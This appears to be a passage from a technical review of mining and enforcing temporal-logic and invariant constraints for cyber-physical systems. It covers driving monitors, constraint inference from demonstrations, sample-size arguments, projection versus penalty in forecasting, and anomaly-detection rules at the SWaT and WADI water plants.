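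In one task, a car followed another and had to stay between 5 and 15 metres behind it. In the other, a car had to change lanes to avoid hitting traffic cones. Each task had 2,000 drives for training and 400 for testing.

| | Following a car | Avoiding cones |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drives in the data | about 15% | about 5% |
| Unsafe drives that the monitor detected | 77% | 96% |
| Alarms that were correct | 95% | 81% |
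| Time to mine ten formulas | 16 hours | 1.3 hours |

Two of the three older methods in the comparison classified every car-following drive as safe, so they were right 83% of the time but missed all 69 unsafe drives. The new monitor did much better than those two, although it still missed about 16 of the unsafe drives.

One of the mined formulas for following a car was

eventually[321,∞] always(black pixels < 37.6).

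Nesterini and colleagues read the formula as a rule against getting too close to a black object. A recording has a last step, and "always" at the last step covers only that step, so on any recording longer than 321 steps the whole formula holds exactly when the last image has fewer than 38 black pixels. A count of 38 or more is a sensible warning sign in a simulation where the car in front is black and dark boxes can confuse the camera, but it would be a poor one at night or behind a white van.

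The researchers tested only simulated driving and assumed noise-free sensors. They expect the method to do well in real conditions too, but have not shown this. Their labels also came from a distance rule written by people, so mining extended that rule to new measurements but still depended on it. Because the formulas describe safe drives, they belong in a monitor, as the red-light rule does.

### Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

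Recordings of a robot's accidents are dangerous to collect. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) try to learn what a robot must avoid from safe demonstrations alone. They assume that they know the reward, a number that measures how well the robot does the task, and that the demonstrator earned the highest reward the constraints allowed. So if the demonstrator passed up a route with a higher reward, a constraint must have ruled it out.

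Suppose a robot on a line earns a reward equal to its position x, so that further right is always better, but it stops at 7 every time. Write the unknown constraint as x − θ ≤ 0. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard description of the best permitted solution to a problem, introduce a multiplier λ for the strength with which the constraint holds the robot back. In this example they require that

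- λ times the slope of x − θ equals the slope of the reward, so λ × 1 = 1
- λ is at least 0, and λ(x − θ) = 0, so a constraint can hold the robot back only where the robot touches it.

Since λ is 1, x − θ must be zero, and θ is 7.

Now suppose that the robot earns the most reward at x = 5 and stops there. The slope of the reward is zero there, so λ is zero and every θ of 5 or more satisfies the conditions, whether 5.1 or 500. A safe demonstration is therefore informative about a constraint only where the constraint kept the robot from earning more.

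Even then, a demonstration usually leaves most of the constraint undetermined. For example, a robot that always takes the shortest permitted path might travel from (0, 0) to (10, 0) by way of (5, 2). A thin wall at x = 5 from y = −3 to y = 2 would explain the detour, but so would a wall reaching down to y = −100, or a solid diamond with corners at the start, the goal, (5, 2) and (5, −3). The demonstration locates one point on the obstacle's edge, and the rest has to come from the learning method's assumptions.

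Different methods can infer different constraints from recorded behaviour. In two of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the robot's position along a line could not go below a hidden limit of −3.0. Their KKT method, with one demonstration per robot, estimated the limit at −2.98 for the first robot and −2.05 for the second. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trains on runs that may break the constraint, estimated −1.23 and −3.99. Both methods were given the form of the constraint and had to estimate only one number. For the second robot, a program that enforced −2.05 would forbid the permitted positions between −3.0 and −2.05, while one that enforced −3.99 would let the robot go well past the real limit. Zhang and colleagues link their method's error to a demonstration that was further from optimal.

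When even the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to recognise unsafe states, using examples that their program generates. The program learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, makes small random changes to the recorded actions and predicts the outcome. It keeps the altered runs that would have earned a higher reward than the demonstration. If the demonstration was the best permitted run and the predictions are right, each of these runs must break the constraint somewhere. The program can't tell at which step this happens, so it trains the network on the average over the steps.

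Each method's score in four simulated mazes was the overlap between the area it marked as unsafe and the true obstacles, divided by the total area that either covered. The new method averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. Every method had to mark 15% of the maze as unsafe, so the scores mainly measure whether it put the obstacles in the right place, and we learn little from them about whether it could judge their size. On five tasks with more complicated simulated robots, policies trained with the new method's constraints broke the true constraints 35% to 97% less often than policies trained with ICSDICE's.

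The method requires a known reward, which is a serious limitation outside a simulator. If warehouse drivers avoid an aisle because its floor is rough, but the researchers' reward counts only distance, the method will wrongly infer that the aisle is prohibited when the drivers only prefer to avoid it.

### How many traces are enough

Suppose an engineer takes the highest flow in n days of records as the limit for the next day. If the n + 1 days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their flows is equally likely, each day is equally likely to have the highest flow. The chance that the new day exceeds all the others is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), and ties make it smaller. With 99 days of records, that chance is at most 1%.

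That figure is an average over all the records the engineer might have collected, and some sets of 99 days are unusually quiet. If the days are independent, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that all 99 fall below the level 1% of days exceed. The mined limit is then too low, and more than 1% of future days will exceed it.

Testing a limit fixed in advance supports a firmer conclusion. Suppose the engineer chooses 1,800 first and then records 299 independent runs, none of which exceeds it. If 1% or more of all runs broke the limit, the chance of seeing no violations in 299 runs would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs break the limit. A single mined maximum needs the same number of runs, by the argument about quiet days. A mined range with both a lower and an upper limit needs 473 because it has more freedom to fit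 the data.

These calculations don't carry over to a large set of rules, and association-rule mining, which searches plant data for conditions that occur together, can produce thousands. Suppose a program starts with 10,000 candidate rules, each of which fails in 2% of runs, and keeps those that hold in all 299 recorded runs. Each rule has a 0.24% chance of being kept (0.98²⁹⁹), so the program will keep about 24, even though each fails twice as often as the 1% that the record seems to guarantee.

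More data helps with this. With 10,000 candidate rules, 1,215 runs are enough to be 95% confident that every rule those runs never broke fails in less than 1% of runs. But 10,000 rules that each fail in just under 1% of runs could together raise almost 100 false alarms per run on average. Freezing the mined set and testing it as a single rule is better. If 299 new runs break none of the rules, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs break any of them.

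The calculation doesn't apply once the system has changed, however many old runs there are. If the city adds a lane, last year's days and tomorrow are no longer exchangeable. Steady growth has the same effect more slowly, because new record highs become normal. The runs also have to be independent. 299 consecutive hours, about twelve and a half days, share the same weather and roadworks, so they contain much less information than 299 hours from different weeks.

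The 100,000 clean simulations of the diesel engine don't give a failure rate either. An optimiser selected difficult inputs for them, so they are good evidence that the oscillation is hard to provoke, but they don't represent ordinary driving.

### Expert ratings and an insulin pump

A mined property, such as "the tank's level is never negative", can pass every statistical test and still be worthless. In *A Constraint Mining Approach to Support Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, Krismayer, Rabiser and Grünbacher (2019) therefore had domain experts judge the constraints their program mined from the logs of two real systems. The constraints covered the occurrence, timing and data of events. The experts considered 74% of them useful for a system that automates industrial plants and 63% for one that controls drones.

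Those are good rates for constraints that nobody had to write, and they support using a miner to suggest constraints for an expert to choose from. The expert still has to reject about a quarter of the suggestions for the plants and more than a third for the drones. A useful constraint may still be false, and people who checked STL formulas in Siu and colleagues' experiment accepted too many. The ratings also don't cover constraints the miner missed.

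Mining has also revealed behaviour that a device's documents don't explicitly describe. *Operational Data-Driven Feedback for Safety Evaluation of Agent-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) presents a program that learns a hybrid automaton from a device's inputs and outputs. A hybrid automaton is a set of modes, each with its own equations, and conditions for switching between them. An insulin pump, for example, might deliver a steady dose in one mode and pause in another when the patient's blood sugar falls. From data on Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump, the program detected a self-adaptation mechanism that the US Food and Drug Administration's certification documents don't explicitly declare.

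This is probably the clearest example of what mining can add. An engineer can't derive from physics how a manufacturer programs a pump, and one who wrote properties from the certification documents would have missed the mechanism. The pump isn't necessarily faulty, since adapting to a patient may be what it should do.

### How mining can preserve a fault

Suppose a valve has never closed properly, so at least 5 litres a minute always flow through it. A miner will produce the property always(flow ≥ 5), which is true of every record, and 299 further runs will confirm it.

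Then a technician repairs the valve. The flow now drops to zero whenever the valve closes, as it should, but a monitor that checks the mined rule raises an alarm. A predictor that enforces the rule still forecasts 5 litres a minute. Operators who treat the rule as a requirement may even suspect the repair and reverse it.

Jin and colleagues suggest using mined requirements to check later versions of a model, which works well if the first version was sound. If the first version had a fault, the mined requirement can be too weak as well as wrong. Taken literally, the result for the diesel engine was that the pressure settles only near the end of the simulation, if at all. If the team had adopted that as the requirement, every later version with the same oscillation would have passed. They recognised the bug by comparing the result with a 10% tolerance, which came from the designers' knowledge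 of the engine.

Labels protect against this only if the person who assigns them recognises the fault. Someone who has worked with the leaking valve for ten years may well label its runs as normal. It helps to store the dates of the records with each mined rule, along with a list of later repairs and changes. An engineer who sees the alarm after the valve is repaired can then check whether the rule predates the repair and, if so, mine it again from new records.

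## What enforcing a true or a false property does to a prediction

The harm done by a false property, such as the rule about the leaking valve, depends on how software enforces it. A penalty only discourages violations, while a projection moves every forecast that violates the property to the nearest permitted one.

A penalty adds the size of the violation to the training error. If ρ is the forecast's robustness, the program minimises

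prediction error + γ · max(0, −ρ),

where γ is the price of a violation. If a road's limit is 2,000 vehicles an hour and the forecast is 2,250, ρ is −250 and a γ of 2 adds 500 to the error. A forecast of 1,900 adds nothing.

To reduce the penalty, the training software has to calculate how ρ changes with the forecast. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2023) turns an STL formula into a chain of simple operations that standard training software can differentiate. The robustness of "always" is a minimum, so only the worst hour affects it. If the flow exceeds the limit at three different hours, each training step corrects just one of them. The paper therefore offers smoothed versions of the minimum and maximum. The tool *GradSTL* (2025) also uses robustness as a training loss.

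### STLnet's algorithm

STLnet corrects forecasts during training and can also correct them after training. Before training, it expands the formula into a list of alternatives, each of which gives a permitted range for every value. A trace satisfies the formula if it fits at least one alternative.

Take the property "always at least 1, and at most 5 at some time in steps 1 to 3", and suppose that the network forecasts (0, 6.1, 7.2, 0.5) for steps 0 to 3. "At some time" produces three alternatives, one for each step that could be the low one:

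| Step that must be at most 5 | Changes to the forecast | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1, 6.1 → 5, 0.5 → 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0 → 1, 7.2 → 5, 0.5 → 1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0 → 1, 0.5 → 1 | 1.5 |

The program chooses the smallest total, so the corrected trace is (1, 6.1, 7.2, 1).

The list of alternatives can get very long. One property in STLnet's tests requires a sequence to be positive at least once and non-positive at least once in each of six five-step windows. Writing this out naively gives 5¹², or about 244 million, alternatives. The program shortens the list by deleting any alternative contained in another, and it builds the list only once.

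During training, the network learns from both the record ω and the corrected forecast ω′ by minimising

β · L(ω̂, ω) + (1 − β) · L(ω̂, ω′),

where ω̂ is the network's own forecast, L measures distance and β sets the balance between the two targets. If the property is true, the targets don't conflict, because a forecast that equals the record needs no correction and has a loss of zero. After training, an engineer can use the network alone, which is faster, or correct its forecasts once more, which guarantees that they satisfy the property.

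### STLnet's results in 2020

Ma and colleagues tested the method on six synthetic sets of 50,000 sequences, one for each of their six types of property. As the paper's *Supplementary Materials* explain, they built each set to satisfy its property, so these tests say nothing about false ones. They used two kinds of network, an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step, and a transformer, which can compare all the steps at once. The transformer's results were more mixed:

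| Property | Error, ordinary training | Error, STLnet without final correction | Error, STLnet with final correction | Satisfied, ordinary training | Satisfied, STLnet without final correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource constraint | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 28% | 89% |
| Consecutive changes | 105.2 | 111.7 | 111.7 | 49% | 76% |
| Temporal correlation | 4.340 | 4.339 | 4.339 | 53% | 61% |
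| Reasonable range | 0.124 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Existence | 2.196 | 1.805 | 1.804 | 9% | 50% |
| Unusual cases | 8.156 | 8.326 | 2.657 | 20% | 20% |

The final correction raised satisfaction to 100% in every row. Ma and colleagues write that STLnet reduced the error for all six properties. This is true for the LSTM, but the transformer's error on consecutive changes rose by about 6%. The whole increase was present before the final correction, which lowered the error very slightly, so it must have come from training. A network that can't match the records exactly may give up some accuracy to reduce violations, even when the property is true. The results are averages over 25 runs with no measure of spread, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

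The large improvement on unusual cases came almost entirely from the final correction. In those sequences, a spike in one quantity raises another to 10 for the next nine steps. The property requires the second quantity to exceed 9, so it nearly specifies the correct value. The printed formula lacks a "not", so none of the sequences would satisfy it as written. Since the correction reduced the error so much, the software presumably used the intended version.

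Ma and colleagues also forecast air pollution in Beijing from a year of hourly readings of six pollutants at 130 locations. STLnet reduced the error at 18 steps ahead by 18.5%, from 162 to 132, but made little difference at five steps. The gain at longer range is good evidence that enforcing properties can help on real data, although the baseline was an ordinary LSTM from 2020.

### When a projection cannot increase the error

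A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The traces that stay below a road's capacity form a convex set, as do those that keep within an energy budget. Let f be the forecast, y the true trace and p the point of the set nearest to f. If y is in the set, the lines from p to f and from p to y meet at an angle of at least 90°, since otherwise a small step from p towards y would come closer to f. It follows that (f − p)·(y − p) ≤ 0, so

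|f − y|² = |f − p|² + |p − y|² − 2(f − p)·(y − p) ≥ |f − p|² + |p − y|².

The squared error therefore falls by at least the square of the correction's length. If a road's capacity is 1,800, the forecast is 2,100 and the true flow is 1,700, correcting the forecast to 1,800 reduces the error from 400 to 100.

The guarantee applies to the trace as a whole, not to each value in it. Suppose two buildings may use at most 10 units of energy in total. The forecast is (6, 6) and the truth is (6, 4). The nearest permitted forecast is (5, 5). This reduces the sum of squared errors from 4 to 2 but makes the first building's forecast worse.

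The result also depends on how the program measures "nearest". STLnet minimises the sum of the absolute changes, which gives the same answer as ordinary distance when each limit applies to a single value. But for the energy budget, (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4) all need a total change of 2, so the program could choose any of them, and choosing (4, 6) would raise the sum of squared errors from 4 to 8. Ties like this may explain why the final correction increased the LSTM's error on consecutive changes from 90.0 to 90.2, since that property also links neighbouring values.

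### Alternatives and curves

A property that contains "or" or "eventually" usually makes the set of allowed values non-convex. Suppose a generator is either off or produces at least 10 megawatts, so the allowed values are at most 0 or at least 10. If the true output is 10 and the forecast is 4, moving the forecast to the nearest allowed value, 0, increases the error from 6 to 10.

Enforcing a true existence property can make a forecast less accurate by putting an event at the wrong time. Suppose a patrol car comes in one of three hours, and the property requires the forecast to reach 1 in at least one of them. The truth is (0, 0, 1) and the forecast is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The smallest correction raises the first value to 1, which predicts the car two hours early and increases the sum of squared errors from 0.74 to 1.58.

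A forecast that violates a true property may still be the best one available. If a generator is off half the time and produces 10 megawatts the other half, a forecast of 5 has an average squared error of 25. Moving the forecast to 0 or 10 satisfies the property but doubles the error to 50. *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* (Nespoli, Biswas and Medici, 2025) shows that curved constraints have the same effect. For example, a wind turbine's output grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed. If the speed is equally likely to be 4 or 8 m/s, the average speed is 6 and the average of the cubes is 288, but 6³ is only 216. The best separate forecasts of speed and power therefore don't lie on the turbine's power curve.

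Projecting a forecast onto a curved constraint isn't guaranteed to improve it, but *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does if the truth is close enough to the corrected forecast. The truth can be further away when the constraint is nearly straight. The correction improved forecasts of American death rates and Australian unemployment rates, which give curved constraints because they are ratios.

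### A road capacity that is out of date

If the property is false, the guarantee no longer holds even when the set is convex, because the true trace may lie outside the set. Suppose a property limits a road's flow to 2,000 vehicles an hour, which was the road's capacity before the city added a lane. If the predictor forecasts 2,250 and the true flow is 2,300, the projection lowers the forecast to 2,000 and increases the error from 50 to 300.

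But the same false limit can improve other forecasts. If the true flow that hour had been 1,950, the correction would have reduced the error from 300 to 50. Nespoli and colleagues give the general condition. Here, the correction helps when the true flow is below 2,125, the midpoint between the corrected forecast of 2,000 and the original 2,250.

Engineers can use this to test a doubtful limit. They can collect past hours in which the predictor forecast about 2,250 and calculate the average flow that the sensors recorded. If that average is below 2,125, the correction reduces the average squared error, even if the limit is sometimes wrong. If it is above 2,125, the correction increases the error. The test measures only average error, so a limit can pass it and still make the predictions too low in the few hours of heavy traffic that matter most.

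A penalty does less damage than the final correction, because training also pulls the forecast toward the records. Suppose STLnet's L is the squared distance and the records for some hour always show 2,300. With the stale limit, the best forecast in training is 2,300β + 2,000(1 − β). If β is 0.5, the forecast is 2,150, and the error is 150 vehicles instead of 300. If the engineer then adds the final correction, the forecast drops to 2,000 and the error is 300 again.

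When a network is trained with the projection built in, any raw forecast above 2,000 becomes 2,000. Raw forecasts of 2,050 and 2,300 then produce the same error, so training cannot favour the better one. If an engineer later discovers the mistake and removes the limit, the network may never have learned to forecast heavy traffic and may need retraining.

### Experiments with correct constraints

When the constraint is true, enforcing it exactly can help enormously. In *Exactness Matters for Physical Rule Enforcement* (2026), Kim tested networks that forecast the flow of an incompressible fluid, for which as much fluid must enter each small region as leaves it. The networks forecast 100 steps, using each forecast as the input to the next. If the ordinary network's squared error at the last step is 100, the others scored as follows:

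| Method | Relative squared error after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100 |
| Penalty in training | 251 |
| Ordinary network, with projection added afterwards | 1.2 |
| Network trained and run with projection at every step | 0.6 |

The penalty's poor result is uncertain because its error varied widely between runs, but the advantage of projection is far too large to be chance. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) similarly found that training through a projection was more accurate than adding the projection after training or using a penalty. *Pinet* (2025) gives an example of why adding it after training can be worse. The best permitted answer is x − 2, but a network trained without the constraint gives an answer above the upper limit, x, so the projection moves it only to x.

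Kim's result depends on a projection that leaves every true state unchanged. For flow through a tube or around a cylinder, only an approximate correction was available, and it slightly altered true states. Applying it more strongly brought the forecasts closer to the physical law but often made them less accurate. The distance the correction moved the true states best predicted the loss of accuracy.

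The same measurement would reveal the outdated road capacity. If an engineer applies the limit to last month's records and the program changes a recorded 2,300 to 2,000, either the limit or the sensor is wrong. The sensor may well be at fault, as the impossible accelerations in Argoverse 2 show, so someone has to look at the road before changing the limit.

A true law can also help without constraining the forecast. Lehembre, Audigane and colleagues (2026), in *Physical knowledge on historical data matters more than enforcing physical constraints*, forecast groundwater levels at 12 French wells. They used equations for water movement through soil to estimate unmeasured quantities, such as the water held above the aquifer, and gave these estimates to the network as inputs. As their title indicates, this mattered more than making the forecast obey the equations. It may also be safer when the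 equations may be wrong, because the network can learn to give a bad estimate little weight.

### Experiments with wrong constraints

The clearest test of a false rule comes from Patel and Damiano (2026), in *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models*. They generated sequences that pass through several stages in a fixed order and had a program infer the stages from noisy observations. The program always returned the most probable sequence that satisfied its rules. They kept the fitted model the same and changed only the rules, using 150 test sequences each time:

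| Rules given to the program | Steps labelled correctly | Sequences that satisfied the given rules | Sequences that satisfied the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Order of stages omitted | 98.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Two stages in the wrong order | 92.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Contradictory | no output | no output | 0% |

Omitting the rule about order made almost no difference, but reversing two stages made every sequence invalid. This agrees with An and colleagues' finding that missing guidance does less harm than misleading guidance, although the model had largely learned the omitted rule from its training data.

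The contradictory rules were arguably less dangerous than the false one, because an operator notices when a program returns nothing. With the reversed order, a monitor checking the given rules would have found no violations, and an accuracy of 92.8% would not have looked alarming either.

Patel and Damiano also derive how far a false rule changes the model's beliefs. Let μ(S) be the probability, before any rule applies, that a sequence satisfies the supplied rules S, and μ(T) the same for the true rules T. The distance between the resulting distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

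1 − μ(S and T) / max(μ(S), μ(T)).

If the sequences that satisfy the true rules have 90% of the probability, and an overly strict version of the rules keeps only 60 of those 90 percentage points, the distance is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or one third. When two rules require opposite orders, no sequence satisfies both and the distance is 1.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between a penalty and a hard constraint for networks that choose among labels. One of its rules is that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to a car standing still at a green light with a clear road, perhaps because it has broken down. A hard constraint reduces that probability to zero and scales up the other options until they total 100%. A penalty only biases the network against that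 prediction.

They also tested constraints that language models had written from English descriptions, and found that mistakes in a well-formed formula can have little effect on the predictions. That is plausible for formulas that are too loose, because the network may never predict the extra outputs they allow. Formulas that are too strict are more dangerous, because a network with a hard constraint can't predict a correct answer that its formula excludes.

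Random errors in otherwise sound knowledge seem to do limited harm. *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) trained models on data together with approximate statements about the outputs to expect in different regions. After the researchers randomly shifted or deleted some of these statements, the models still beat one trained on data alone in 35 of 36 conditions. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) reports a similar tolerance, as long as the knowledge is reasonably close to the truth.

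These results may understate the harm from a stale capacity limit. The random shifts averaged zero and were independent of each other, so an error in one statement could offset an error in the next. A stale limit is wrong in the same direction every busy hour. Wrong coefficients in physics-informed networks, where no data could correct them, are a better guide to the damage such an error can do.

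### Penalty, correction or alarm

A prediction can satisfy every enforced constraint and still be false. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two models have to name Alice's spouse. One names her sibling, which breaks a rule, and the other gives an answer that breaks no rule but is also wrong. *CAffNet* (2026) acknowledges that the guarantees of constrained networks don't ensure that the constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate.

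A correction suits properties that engineers have strong reasons to believe hold in every state, such as "a vehicle count is never negative", especially if the permitted traces form a convex set. The program should also store the uncorrected forecast, because a sudden run of large corrections means that either the predictor has gone wrong or the property no longer holds, and nobody will notice them if the program keeps only the corrected values.

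A penalty suits a property that is roughly right and that engineers can check against the training records. An approximate relation between traffic and air pollution fits well, because the network can depart from it where the data clearly contradict it. Engineers can choose the penalty's weight by comparing errors on records kept out of training. If the best weight is close to zero, the property isn't improving the predictions.

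An alarm is better than enforcement if the property may have expired, if people can break it, or if its rare exceptions are dangerous. For the road with the new lane, the alarm would leave the forecast at 2,250 and report that it exceeds the stated capacity by 250. If the sensors then record 2,300, the engineer has good reason to check the limit. An alarm can give the same reason to check a limit mined from too few days. Alarms need someone to respond to them, or a safe default such as a fixed timetable for the traffic signals, and operators will learn to ignore them if false alarms are frequent.

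The choice also depends on whether the records are relevant. When an official closes a bridge for a marathon, records from past Sundays with the bridge open are a poor guide to traffic during the closure. A penalty would let those records pull the forecast back towards 900 vehicles an hour, so it is better to correct the forecast to nearly zero. The correction should cover only the hours of the closure, and the official needs a way to cancel it if the marathon is called off.

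## Engineers' rules against mined rules at two water plants

Constraints from different origins are easier to compare when they apply to the same system. For each of two test water plants in Singapore, engineers have derived rules from the plant's design and researchers have mined rules from its records. The rules are invariants, conditions that should hold at every moment of normal operation. Software checks them every second and raises an alarm if one fails, because a failure may mean that equipment has broken or someone is attacking the plant. Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, tested both kinds of rule on the same attacks.

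### The plants and their records

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working plant that produces up to five gallons of drinking water a minute. It doses raw water with chemicals, filters it, removes the chlorine and forces it through a fine membrane. Water Distribution (WADI) is a scaled-down city supply network. Its two 2,500-litre tanks feed elevated reservoirs, which supply six consumer tanks according to a preset demand pattern. Surplus water returns to the start.

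| | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 24 | 67 |
| Pumps, valves and other actuators | 27 | 36 |
| Days of normal operation | 7 | 14 |
| Days with attacks | 4 | 2 |
| Types of attack | 36 | 15 |

Both plants record every reading once a second. Feng and colleagues mined rules from the first five days at SWaT and the first 12 days at WADI, used the next two days to tune the mining, and tested the rules on the days with attacks. In the WADI attacks, an insider who knew the process falsified readings or took over equipment, for example to make a tank overflow or cut off the consumers' water.

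### Deriving rules from a design

Yoong, Palleti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a method that needs no records, so engineers can use it before anyone builds the plant. They listed eight things that SWaT has to do, such as tracking the level of water in its tanks, and the kind of equipment that does each. They then marked which kinds depend on each other and split the eight functions into 30 narrower ones, until the entries referred to particular pumps, valves and sensors. For each group of connected parts, an engineer judges which combinations of states are normal. The inlet valve and the level sensor of the first tank have four combinations:

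| Inlet valve | Tank level | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Low | Normal |
| Open | High | Anomalous (the tank could overflow) |
| Closed | Low | Anomalous (the tank could run dry) |
| Closed | High | Normal |

Each added two-state part doubles the number of possible combinations of states, so a group of ten has 1,024. Yoong and colleagues therefore trained a program to generalise from the engineer's judgements. They built checkers for two invariants, and neither raised a false alarm on the SWaT records or in tests at the plant.

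Deriving rules from a design takes a lot of skilled work. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025) mention in *GeCos Replacing Experts* that experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT and failed. A full model is much harder to derive than a list of rules, but the difficulty helps explain why Feng and colleagues had only 38 engineers' rules for SWaT and 22 for WADI.

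Engineers can also reverse a design rule by mistake. Using a drawing of a tank, Feng and colleagues explain that the inlet valve should be open when the level is low. But the rule they print, which also appears in their conference slides, requires the valve to be open when the level is high, one of the anomalous combinations in the table above. A predictor that enforced this rule would forecast water flowing into a full tank.

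### Mining rules from the records

Feng and colleagues' program first turns each second of the record into a list of true statements. For pumps and valves this is easy, because "pump 1 is on" is either true or false. For sensors, the program produces statements in two ways:

- **From changes in a reading.** A tank's level might rise by 0.5 mm a second while it fills, fall by 0.5 mm while it drains, and otherwise stay almost still. The program fits a set of bell curves to the recorded changes, with a penalty for using too many, and notes which curve each change most probably belongs to.
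- **From switches.** The program collects the seconds at which a pump or valve switched and checks whether one reading, or a weighted sum of several, predicts another to within a small tolerance ε every time. If a valve always closes at a level of about 800 mm, the program creates the statements "level below 800 − ε" and "level above 800 + ε".

This gave 195 statements for SWaT and 440 for WADI. The program then applied association-rule mining, a technique first developed to find products that shoppers buy together. It looks for rules of the form "if X, then Y", where X and Y are groups of statements. The support σ of a group is the share of seconds in which all its statements are true. The program keeps a rule only if

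σ(X and Y) / σ(X) = 1,

which means that the training record contains no exception.

A rule without exceptions can still be a coincidence, so the program also requires σ(X and Y) to exceed both a fixed share θ of the record and a fraction γ of the support of the rule's rarest statement. The program tries many values of θ and γ and chooses the pair that yields the most rules while keeping false alarms on the two tuning days below a tolerance. Feng and colleagues used tolerances of 1 second in 10,000 and 1 second in 1,000, which produced a smaller and a larger set of rules for each plant.

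These limits exclude rare states from the rules. For the larger SWaT set, θ was 0.08, so no rule can include a state that occupied less than 8% of the five training days, or 9.6 hours. For the smaller set, θ was 0.32, which raises the minimum to over 38 hours. If a backup pump ran only 5% of the time, the miner could still learn "if the valve is closed, the pump is off", but not what must be true while the pump is running.

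Lowering the limit would admit rules with very little evidence. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) accepted rules from SWaT that were supported by only one of 410,400 rows. It used them to remove normal behaviour from a list of attack patterns, but a rule based on one second of data would be almost worthless as an alarm.

### The results on the days with attacks

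The table gives the share of attack seconds in which at least one rule failed, and the share of normal seconds in which this happened, which is the false alarm rate. Long attacks dominate the first figure, so Feng and colleagues also calculated an average that weights every type of attack equally.

| Rules | Number of rules | Attack seconds flagged | Average over attack types | Normal seconds flagged |
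|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, engineers | 38 | 75.9% | 30.4% | 0.51% |
| SWaT, smaller mined set | 5,805 | 70.9% | 29.6% | 0.03% |
| SWaT, larger mined set | 17,737 | 78.8% | 49.1% | 0.12% |
| WADI, engineers | 22 | 46.5% | 50.9% | 0.60% |
| WADI, smaller mined set | 3,259 | 41.1% | 53.8% | 0.02% |
| WADI, larger mined set | 45,847 | 47.4% | 55.5% | 0.21% |

The larger mined sets did better than the engineers' rules on every measure. On a normal day at SWaT, the engineers' rules would sound an alarm for about 440 seconds and the larger mined set for about 104.

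Feng and colleagues also counted how many types of attack each set detected. They counted a type as detected if the rules flagged a share of its seconds above one, three or five times the set's own false-alarm rate. This makes the test easier for a set with few false alarms, so it is fairer to compare sets at similar thresholds. At SWaT, the engineers' rules detected 18 of the 36 types when they had to flag more than 0.51% of an attack's seconds. The larger mined set detected 31 types with a threshold of 0.60%. This difference is the study's best evidence that mining found things the engineers had missed.

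The smaller SWaT set flagged fewer attack seconds than the engineers' rules, although Feng and colleagues write that it also detects better than those rules. It detected 15 attack types at a threshold of only about 0.15%, so it can't have detected more than 15 at the threshold where the engineers' rules detected 18. Its advantage is that it raised about a seventeenth as many false alarms. At WADI, the engineers' 22 rules detected 14 of the 15 types and the larger mined set detected all 15.

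The comparison of false alarms isn't quite fair to the engineers. The miner's settings were tuned on two days of normal records, and the paper describes no similar step for the engineers' rules. Someone with the same records could have loosened or removed the rules that raised the most false alarms. Part of the gap is therefore due to tuning rather than to where the rules came from.

### A tank level of 60 or 59.04

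One of the engineers' WADI rules required a valve to be off whenever the level in a tank was below 60. It caused 55 false alarms during the test. The miner found the same rule with a threshold of 59.0399179104, which caused none.

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to sensor noise. Suppose the true level is 60.3 and the valve is correctly open, but the sensor reads 59.7. The engineers' rule raises an alarm although the plant is working as designed. The mined rule raises an alarm only when the reading falls below 59.04. Its threshold comes from readings taken when equipment switched, minus the tolerance ε, so it already allows for some noise. A valve that takes a few seconds to close could cause the same false alarms, since the level would drop below 60 while the valve was still moving.

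In either case, the engineers were right about how the valve should behave, but they mistakenly applied a rule about the true level to a sensor reading. Anyone who knew how noisy the sensor was could have lowered the threshold to 59 by hand.

The lower threshold can also miss attacks. If an attacker opens the valve at a level of 59.5, this violates the engineers' rule but not the mined one. The mined threshold is specific to the old sensor. A noisier replacement could bring the false alarms back, while a more precise one would leave the threshold lower than it needs to be.

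This example explains only a small part of the difference in false alarms. The two test days contain 172,800 seconds, and 0.60% of them is about 1,040. The 55 false alarms are therefore roughly 5% of the total, about the average for one of 22 rules.

### Why the number of rules says little about coverage

At SWaT, 5,805 mined rules flagged fewer seconds of attack than 38 rules written by engineers. At WADI, a set of 45,847 rules detected one more type of attack than a set of 3,259, but raised about ten times as many false alarms.

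The counting method inflates these numbers. Suppose four statements are always true at the same seconds, for example because one switch controls four valves. The miner divides the four statements into an "if" part and a "then" part in every possible way, which gives 2⁴ − 2 = 14 rules. Ten such statements give 1,022 rules, all expressing the single fact that the ten are true at the same times. Feng and colleagues remove redundant rules, but their definition of redundancy keeps all 14.

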